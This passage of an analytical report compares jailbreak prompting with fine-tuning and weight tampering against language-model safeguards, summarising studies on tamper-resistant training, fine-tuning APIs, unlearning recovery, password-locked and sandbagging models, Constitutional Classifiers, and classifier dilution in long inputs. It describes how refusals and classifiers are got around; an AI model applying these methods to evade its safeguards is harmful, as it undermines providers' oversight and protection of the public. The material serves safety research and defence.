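The biology comparison used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. In August 2025, a fully jailbroken o3 would therefore have been about as useful to an attacker as the weights of gpt-oss plus an expensive training run. The attacker would also have had to get past OpenAI's filters and account checks, which the comparison left out.

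OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the release and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

That conclusion is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026. OpenAI will remove o3 from the API on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model, as of March 2026, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

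### Training open weights to resist tampering

If developers could publish weights that resisted retraining, weight access would give an attacker less, and the security gap would narrow from the other side. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences of this kind. One of the best known, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates attacks during safety training. At each step, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that future attacked copies will be safer. In simplified form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

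$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L(A(\theta))\right]$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, $L$ measures its harmfulness, and $\mathbb{E}_{A}$ is the average over the simulated attacks. A separate term in the training objective rewards the model for staying useful.

SEAM, a more recent defence, tries to make an attack ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful data and $g_u$ the gradient for useful tasks. When an attacker takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data, the model's error on useful tasks changes by about

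$$-\eta\, g_u \cdot g_h$$

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes $g_u \cdot g_h$ negative and the change in error positive. Every step towards compliance should then also make the model less capable, so an attacker might get a model that complies with every request but can do very little.

These defences have mostly done badly in tests by other researchers. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They tested 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and rejected any result where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a knowledge test. Without this limit, some attacks looked more successful than they were. One made Qwen3 8B highly compliant but cut its accuracy from 59%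 to 18%.

Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest score on Llama 3 8B by 0.12, the largest reduction among the five defended versions, but few developers would accept the loss of knowledge that came with it. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, though some of that loss came from answering in the wrong format.

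Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. In a small test of larger models, the attacks worked about as well on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B as on the 8-billion-weight versions.

Defences against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against two such attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, the stronger attack, which edits the weights directly, raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to 96% on AdvBench and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench. They counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so these figures overstate what a single attempt would achieve. A much smaller search still had most of the effect.

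TAR held up better, but it is hard to tell by how much, because Kuo and colleagues report two different success rates against it for what they describe as the same full search. On HarmBench, they report 33% in their main results, up from 29% with no attack, but 77% elsewhere. On AdvBench, the two figures are closer, at 62% and 68%.

The weaker attack supplies the opening words of the model's reply, which some APIs also let customers do. It raised the success rate against SEAM by only 4 to 9 percentage points, so the attack that needed the weights was far more effective on this model. Kuo and colleagues also propose adding training against weight editing to the defences. This lowered the success rates of both attacks by 10% to 20%, but attackers still had a good chance of success.

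Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defences have withstood only several hundred training steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, they think a defence can at best make tampering sufficiently difficult. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has shown more promise.

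Defences against harmful fine-tuning have worked best against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short fine-tuning attack that used very little harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither of the two defences they tuned against the short attack brought the score below 0.82 on any model. Anyone with the weights can choose the stronger attack. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can limit how long customers train and what data they use, so a defence like Booster might be more useful there.

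### Fine-tuning APIs for closed models

After the early attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, many providers began to screen the data that customers upload to their fine-tuning APIs. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer services were safer. Its main experiments covered four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, two Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google did not.

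The screening did not prevent the attack. On the 0-to-1 scale used by Hossain and colleagues, the strongest version scored close to 1 on all seven models, whereas none of several well-known prompt-only jailbreaks scored above 0.6. The most recent models were sometimes the most vulnerable. Training jobs on closed models cost about $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours. For GPT-4.1, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a researcher's time. Murphy and colleagues also attacked two open models with about eight billion weights each, and found that as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals.

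Three of the four OpenAI models kept roughly their original scores on a general knowledge test, and the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost some ability. But Murphy and colleagues point out that the harmfulness score measures how direct and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. The results are therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning overrode the models' safeguards, and weaker evidence that the models gave competent help with something dangerous.

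Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that customers can fine-tune means "simultaneously releasing its evil twin". This fairly describes what happened to the refusals, but it leaves out the external safeguards and oversight that the provider keeps. However, the harmful answers reached the researchers, so any filters that were running did not stop them.

A fine-tuning API therefore gives customers more control over a closed model than ordinary API access does, but less than weight access would. Fine-tuning removes the model's refusals about as easily as it removes those of an open model, and the change lasts, unlike an override through the context. But the customer has to upload the training data, which gives the provider one good opportunity to catch the attack before it works. The customer is also limited to the training methods the provider offers, while someone with the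 weights can edit them directly or run the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

The biggest change since that study is that OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, a process that runs until January 2027. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It also scheduled fine-tuned versions of several old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for removal in October 2026. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that it was responding to attacks.

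Other companies have continued to offer fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft announced on its Foundry blog that existing customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Foundry (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Murphy and colleagues had successfully attacked both models through OpenAI's own service. According to the software vendor Tessl, business customers could also still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock after OpenAI's announcement in May. No later test of either service appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Google has since started screening training data or Amazon has improved its screening.

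## Studies that try prompts and fine-tuning on the same models

Most experiments test either prompts or fine-tuning, each with its own models, requests and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell how much of one method's success the other could match. A few studies have tried both on the same models. When a model has the relevant knowledge but training has suppressed it, fine-tuning usually recovers far more than a prompt does. A prompt can do better when the model never learned the material, because the prompt can supply it.

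### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget a subject. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to try to remove biology knowledge that could help someone develop a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model per method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then ran eleven attacks. Five changed only the model's input text, two altered its internal values while it ran (one of these amounts to a soft prompt), and four changed its weights, three of them by fine-tuning.

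The score was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting, lowered that to 26%. The best prompt then raised the score to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Prompts did better against another method, ELM, raising the score from 24% to 38%, but tampering raised it to 71%.

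One way to compare the two routes is to ask what share of the tampering gain a prompt achieves:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{best prompt score} - \text{score before attack}}{\text{best tampering score} - \text{score before attack}}$$

The share is 2/40, or 5%, for representation rerouting and 14/47, or about 30%, for ELM. It ranges from about 3% to 26% for the other six methods. The small shares are approximate because the published scores are rounded. If these prompts were a good substitute for changing the weights, the shares would be close to 100%.

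Fine-tuning also worked very quickly. A single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text could hardly have taught a model the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. (Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs with 50 steps and 400 examples. The single-step result doesn't depend on which is right.)

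Che and colleagues argue that these attacks are useful for testing closed models too. People who search for harmful prompts can only report the worst one they found, and the real worst case could be much worse, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Engineers design buildings for heavier loads than they expect, and fine-tuning can similarly test a model against a stronger attack than it is expected to face. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat a sixth prompt attack on 60 of the 65, one that the UK AI Security Institute contributed and kept secret from the rest of the team.

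Fine-tuning therefore usually sets an upper limit on what prompting can achieve, so if fine-tuning can't bring out an ability, a prompt probably can't either. This pattern has a few exceptions, and no theorem guarantees it.

Prompting and fine-tuning also seem to exploit different weaknesses. Across the 65 models, the success rates of different prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97). They were generally less correlated with the success rates of tampering attacks, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of attack work through different mechanisms. If prompting worked like a small amount of fine-tuning, we would expect the same models to be vulnerable to both.

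The prompt attacks don't exactly match what an API customer can do. Two of the five used gradients, which a customer can't compute. But each attack had to work for every question, whereas a real attacker can write a new prompt each time. The results also include no long-context attacks. Che and colleagues tried many-shot attacks, found them consistently unsuccessful and left them out. Llama 3 8B accepts only about 8,000 tokens, so that failure is weak evidence about models that accept a million.

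Che and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more relevant to the erosion argument because it concerns refusals. They attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine closely related models are a small sample.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Measuring how much knowledge a model retains after unlearning is hard. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models with about seven billion weights to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can then try to bring out the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when the password is included.

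For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject often recovered ability in other subjects too.

Because an attacker may have no good demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the ability to write code but did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

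Examples in the prompt were less reliable. The multiple-choice prompts included one correctly answered question, and the researchers had trained the locked model to answer badly despite it. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that a few examples in the prompt sometimes fail where fine-tuning usually closes the gap. A prompt with hundreds of examples might have done better. They also warn that their models are a poor test of jailbreaks, since they made no special effort to make the models resist them.

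A short prompt, the password, completely unlocks each of these models. Some mathematical results on prompting also guarantee that an effective prompt exists, but that is of little use to an attacker who can't find it. Passwords are an extreme case because the researchers trained the models to ignore wrong ones.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team tried to identify which of another team's models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. The other team had prepared five models, including two versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The investigating team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It was wrong about four of the five models and reported that "the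 only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was right only about Oak, whose score had risen by eight percentage points with better prompting.

In the next phase, the second team could also train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration exposed Cedar, and analysis after the contest found that the same method brought out Oak's full ability. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models weren't underperforming didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. So if the developer has hidden an ability and not just trained the model to refuse, an attacker with the weights may still need at least one good answer to the kind of question they want to ask.

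These results probably overstate fine-tuning's advantage over prompting somewhat. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock by training than models that hide an ability for other reasons. Cedar was also unusually hard to unlock with a prompt. Its password was a string of reserved tokens that text doesn't normally produce, so a customer of a text-only API might not have been able to send it even if they knew it.

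### The ability cost of jailbreaks

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than it is capable of. This is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because grading a bomb design takes an expert and the original model's best answer is unknown. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this in three ways:

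- They added a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions on a subject, such as biology or maths.
- They fine-tuned the model to refuse questions on that subject.
- They reworded school maths problems so that they involved bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the refusals that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had.

They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the originals:

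$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. A tax of 91% means after the jailbreak it solved only about 8% of the problems it attempted.

That loss of accuracy came from PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Neither fine-tuning nor many-shot prompts with 50, 100 or 200 examples reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy much in maths or biology. On the largest Llama model, with 405 billion weights, many-shot prompting was one of only two attacks that consistently preserved accuracy. This is probably because the examples leave the question unchanged, while the most damaging attacks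 rewrite the instructions around it.

The many-shot attack's weakness was its low success rate. Against Llama 3.1 70B with a system prompt forbidding biology, it got an answer to fewer than 20% of the questions. If those answers were 79% accurate, like the original model's, the attacker would have received correct answers to fewer than 16% of all the questions. The tax excludes refusals, so it can't show whether the questions the model answered were easier than the rest.

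Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much ability as smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that more capable Claude models lost less. Across 28 jailbreaks, the average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The choice of attacks may explain much of the difference between the two papers' results. Most of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, which stronger models are better at reading, but greater ability may not help as much when an attack changes the request itself. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under an attack that put an optimised prefix in front of an unchanged question.

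Some results from the Claude experiments suggest that long prompts could reduce performance more than Nikolić and colleagues found. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to cause larger losses, even among the nine that didn't use ciphers (a rank correlation of 0.72). Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the heaviest reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic biology task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

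However, only one of the 28 jailbreaks was a many-shot prompt, and it used harmless examples. Long prompts also don't always reduce ability. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on 20 harmless chemistry tasks with a jailbreak prompt containing an extremely detailed worked example than with a similar prompt that had the same example but no jailbreak.

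A prompt with up to 200 examples therefore seems to reduce a model's ability only slightly when it works. The reduction at several hundred thousand tokens is unknown, but it could well be larger, since several of the models in the experiments on harmless tasks did worse as the context grew.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on WMDP-Bio.

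They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with earlier defences.

Putting the relevant abstract in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well with just that one abstract in the prompt, though they had remained weak after training on the whole collection. The two attacks were tested on different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

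This reverses the order that Che and colleagues found. Fine-tuning easily restores suppressed knowledge because the knowledge is still in the weights. If the knowledge is absent, fine-tuning has to teach a whole subject well enough for the model to recall any part of it, whereas a prompt only has to supply the facts needed for the current question, which the model can read directly. The experiments with invented facts on Gemini 1.5 Flash gave results in the same direction. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to estimate the worst that prompts can do when they add new information.

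Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that this would happen. Even after perfect unlearning, which would leave a model as if it had never seen the forbidden material, a user can describe the missing concept in the prompt, and the model can combine that description with what it still knows. In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model that must not reason about tigers. The model still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean, so a user can restore the concept by defining a tiger as a big, striped cat. Removing those ideas too would damage the model's knowledge of zebras and other permitted subjects. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. Their paper reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' results support its argument, at least for single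 facts.

The open-book test is an easy case for an attacker because the answer was in the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model with a search tool to add little in such cases, because people could search for themselves. A harder test would check whether a filtered model can combine information from several papers. If it can't, supplying documents would restore less capability than these scores suggest.

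O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit-breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with this defence mostly failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. But fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit-breaking, and no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the abstract in the prompt. An ordinary API customer can't carry out that combined attack, so a model with both defences would be better protected behind an API than if its weights were published.

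Filtering also narrows the security gap by reducing what an attacker with the weights can gain from private fine-tuning. People with API access and people with the weights then both depend on the documents they can find.

### Results side by side

The scores in this table aren't comparable between rows, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Model | Target | Result by prompt | Result by fine-tuning | Ability kept |
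|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B | Suppressed biology knowledge | About 3% to 30% of the gain from tampering | At least as good as the best prompt on 64 of 65 versions | 36% to 71% accuracy after the best tampering attack, compared with 70% originally |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Models with about 7 billion weights | Abilities hidden behind a password | A few examples sometimes not enough | One demonstration often enough, or a few hundred for multiple choice | Close to full on three of four tasks |
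| Taylor and colleagues | Two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Abilities hidden behind a password | Unreliable | One correct demonstration enough | Full |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (three sizes) and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Refusals of harmless questions | Many-shot success below 20% in one biology test | Undid the refusals (8B and 70B only) | Nearly all with many-shot or fine-tuning; PAIR lost up to 92% |
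| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered models with 6.9 billion weights | Biology knowledge missing from training | Good scores with the relevant abstract | Little recovered after 10,000 steps | No measured loss of general ability from filtering |
| Shumailov and colleagues | None (argument only) | Unlearned knowledge | Context can put it back | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* | Five Claude models | Ability under 28 jailbreaks | Measured on harmless questions | Not tested | Average loss of 33.1% (Haiku 4.5) to 7.7% (Opus 4.6) |

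### What a decisive test would need

As with harmless tasks, no published test appears to compare long prompts with fine-tuning on a current frontier model. The experiments that include fine-tuning mostly used models with 70 billion weights or fewer, and the prompts in them were short by current standards. A decisive test would need several things:

- **The same model throughout.** The developer would provide the released version, a helpful-only version and a way to fine-tune the released one.
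- **Questions that measure ability as well as compliance.** Some could be harmless questions with known answers that the model has learned to refuse, as in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments. Experts would have to grade a smaller set of realistic tasks.
- **Prompts of every length up to the full context window.** These should include examples of compliance, technical documents, and both together.
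- **Fine-tuning on the same material.** A further version should combine fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, since that was the strongest attack on filtered models.
- **Similar budgets.** Both sides should get the same amount of money, expert time and number of attempts, and the attackers should be free to adapt.

The researchers should first run the test without external safeguards, to isolate the prompt's effect on the model, and then repeat it with the safeguards in place.

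Researchers could then answer the question directly by using the fine-tuned model's score in place of the best tampering score in the share formula. A share near 100% would mean that a long prompt brings out about as much as fine-tuning does on this model. A share of 30% or less, like those for the unlearned Llama models, would be strong evidence against the erosion argument. The answer could differ between refusals and missing knowledge, so researchers should report the two separately.

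Developers are in the best position to run such a study, because they have the weights and can make helpful-only versions of their models. Nikolić and colleagues ask leading companies to give researchers access to such versions. In the meantime, outside researchers could use one of the strongest open-weight models, which they can attack with both prompts and fine-tuning. They could add a set of long prompts to the software that Hossain and colleagues built for their tampering tests.

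## Evidence from deployed API services

Most experiments so far have tested models without the external safeguards that commercial services use. In a commercial service, a long prompt has to get past classifiers as well as the model's refusal training. It also has to work for every question that a dangerous project raises before the provider notices and closes the account.

The added difficulty for attackers varies widely. The best classifiers add hours of expert work to an attack for a few kinds of harm, while publicly available jailbreaks still work on some services.

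### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has described its classifiers in two papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a helpful-only model to write example requests and answers to fit the rules. They then translated and reworded these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks, some with long contexts.

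They fine-tuned two language models on this material. One classifies the customer's input. The other estimates, after each token the main model generates, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so the hundreds of examples of compliance in a long-context attack can't influence it, though they may change how the main model behaves. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates.

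Their aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. A beginner trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers and usually can't spot the wrong ones, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is of limited use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts (the central estimate is 4,720), nobody had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. A software error, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag, made one report look like a universal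 jailbreak at first.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained less strict classifiers, this time for chemical weapons only, and tested them automatically. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The system that withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks was the earlier prototype, so the paper doesn't show that one system both withstood such attacks and kept these increases small.

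### What the 2026 version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the two-classifier design uncovered four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average. One weakness was that an attacker could disguise an exchange so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. The disguise also made the model less capable, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

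The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. The exchange classifier worked better but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they had a lighter classifier screen exchanges first and ran the exchange classifier only on those it flagged.

In the production version, the cheap first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model as it writes. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome:

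$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight CBRN questions. A universal jailbreak is an attack that got such answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
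|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system (probe and classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The costs in the table are relative to the first design, so 3.5 means 3.5% of that design's cost, not 3.5% of the cost of running the model. If the first design added the 23.7% measured in 2025 to the cost of running the model, the production system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models.

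The refusal rates count every refusal, including correct ones, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop didn't come from the new design.

The evidence that the production system is the hardest to break is encouraging but thin. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and the payments to testers also changed between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

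These classifiers cover only CBRN weapons. Anthropic didn't train them to catch requests for help with fraud or hacking, so these results don't measure how well its service resists such requests.

### Classifiers that miss harm in long inputs

An exchange classifier may be at a disadvantage to an output-only classifier because it also processes the prompt, which the attacker writes. If long inputs weaken classifiers as well as models, a long-context attack could get past both.

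In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested this on open classifiers. (A different team proposed the SafeEnd defence.) They took short texts labelled harmful or harmless in existing tests and surrounded each with neutral Wikipedia passages, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They ran 13 classifiers on these inputs, testing two of them at both a strict and a loose setting.

The classifiers caught an average of about 73% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 23% at the longest. The detection rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell by only 15 points, while WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero. Results on harmless texts barely changed on average, so a provider that mainly tracked complaints about wrongful refusals might not notice the drop in detection.

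To test whether length itself reduced detection, the researchers also filled whole inputs with copies of the same harmful text. Detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 for inputs padded with Wikipedia passages. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, meaning that the harmful text made up too small a share of the input. In the six classifiers they examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five.

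The six classifiers caught, on average, 74% of many-shot attacks and 65% of single dangerous requests buried in harmless documents. This difference was modest, even though many-shot attacks should be easier to catch because nearly all of the prompt is harmful, whereas harmless text dilutes a buried request. Detection of many-shot attacks fell from 93% to 39% as they grew 16 times longer.

One classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 11% of the many-shot attacks. In 88% of cases, the invented exchanges led it to output something other than a valid verdict. A provider could block any request that gets no valid verdict, but the failure shows that in-context learning can also affect a classifier that is a language model.

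Chen and colleagues propose two repairs that require no retraining:

- Chunked detection cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one separately and blocks the input if any piece looks harmful. With settings chosen according to input length, it raised scores by 22 points on average across five tests and caught every many-shot attack.
- Attention-head sharpening strengthens the parts of the network that pick out harmful passages. It gained 13 points and needed much less extra computation.

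Chunked detection could produce many more false alarms on long documents. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and these errors are independent. A harmless document of 32,768 words would be cut into 128 pieces of 256 words, so the service would block about 12% of such documents. Checking pieces separately can also miss harm that appears only when they are combined. Exchange classifiers were designed to catch that kind of attack, so a provider would probably need both methods.

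This evidence does not show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers fail in the same way. LongGuard used artificial inputs and did not test any provider's private system, and Anthropic included long-context attacks in its 2025 training data. But Anthropic's results don't rule out the problem, because when Cunningham and colleagues analysed the linear probe on recorded jailbreaks, they cut the conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token window.

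Harmful examples in the context might also weaken the probe. In the SafeEnd experiments, these examples made small models represent a dangerous request as more harmless, and a probe relies on those representations. There appears to be no published test of whether this happens in a model the size of Claude.

### Expert time and the cost of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

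Bypassing safeguards against biological misuse had become much slower. For one leading system, it took 10 minutes and relied on an already public vulnerability. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

That improvement doesn't extend to every kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (its group of test attackers), reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. AISI also found that security varied between providers, depending mostly on how much effort each company had put into its defences. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to attack.

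Open-weight models and the less well defended closed systems took about the same short time to break. For those closed systems, the API barely slows an expert trying to override the safeguards, so long-context learning has little protection to erode. The erosion argument therefore matters most for the best-defended services.

More recent figures suggest that some companies now defend against hacking requests too. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The capabilities that such safeguards protect have also become more valuable to attackers. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed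 run.

Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models under identical conditions. Getting this help cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. The fine-tuning experiments showed that removing refusals from downloaded weights can cost only a few dollars, although those models were much less capable.

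### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

Even a low success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

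$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

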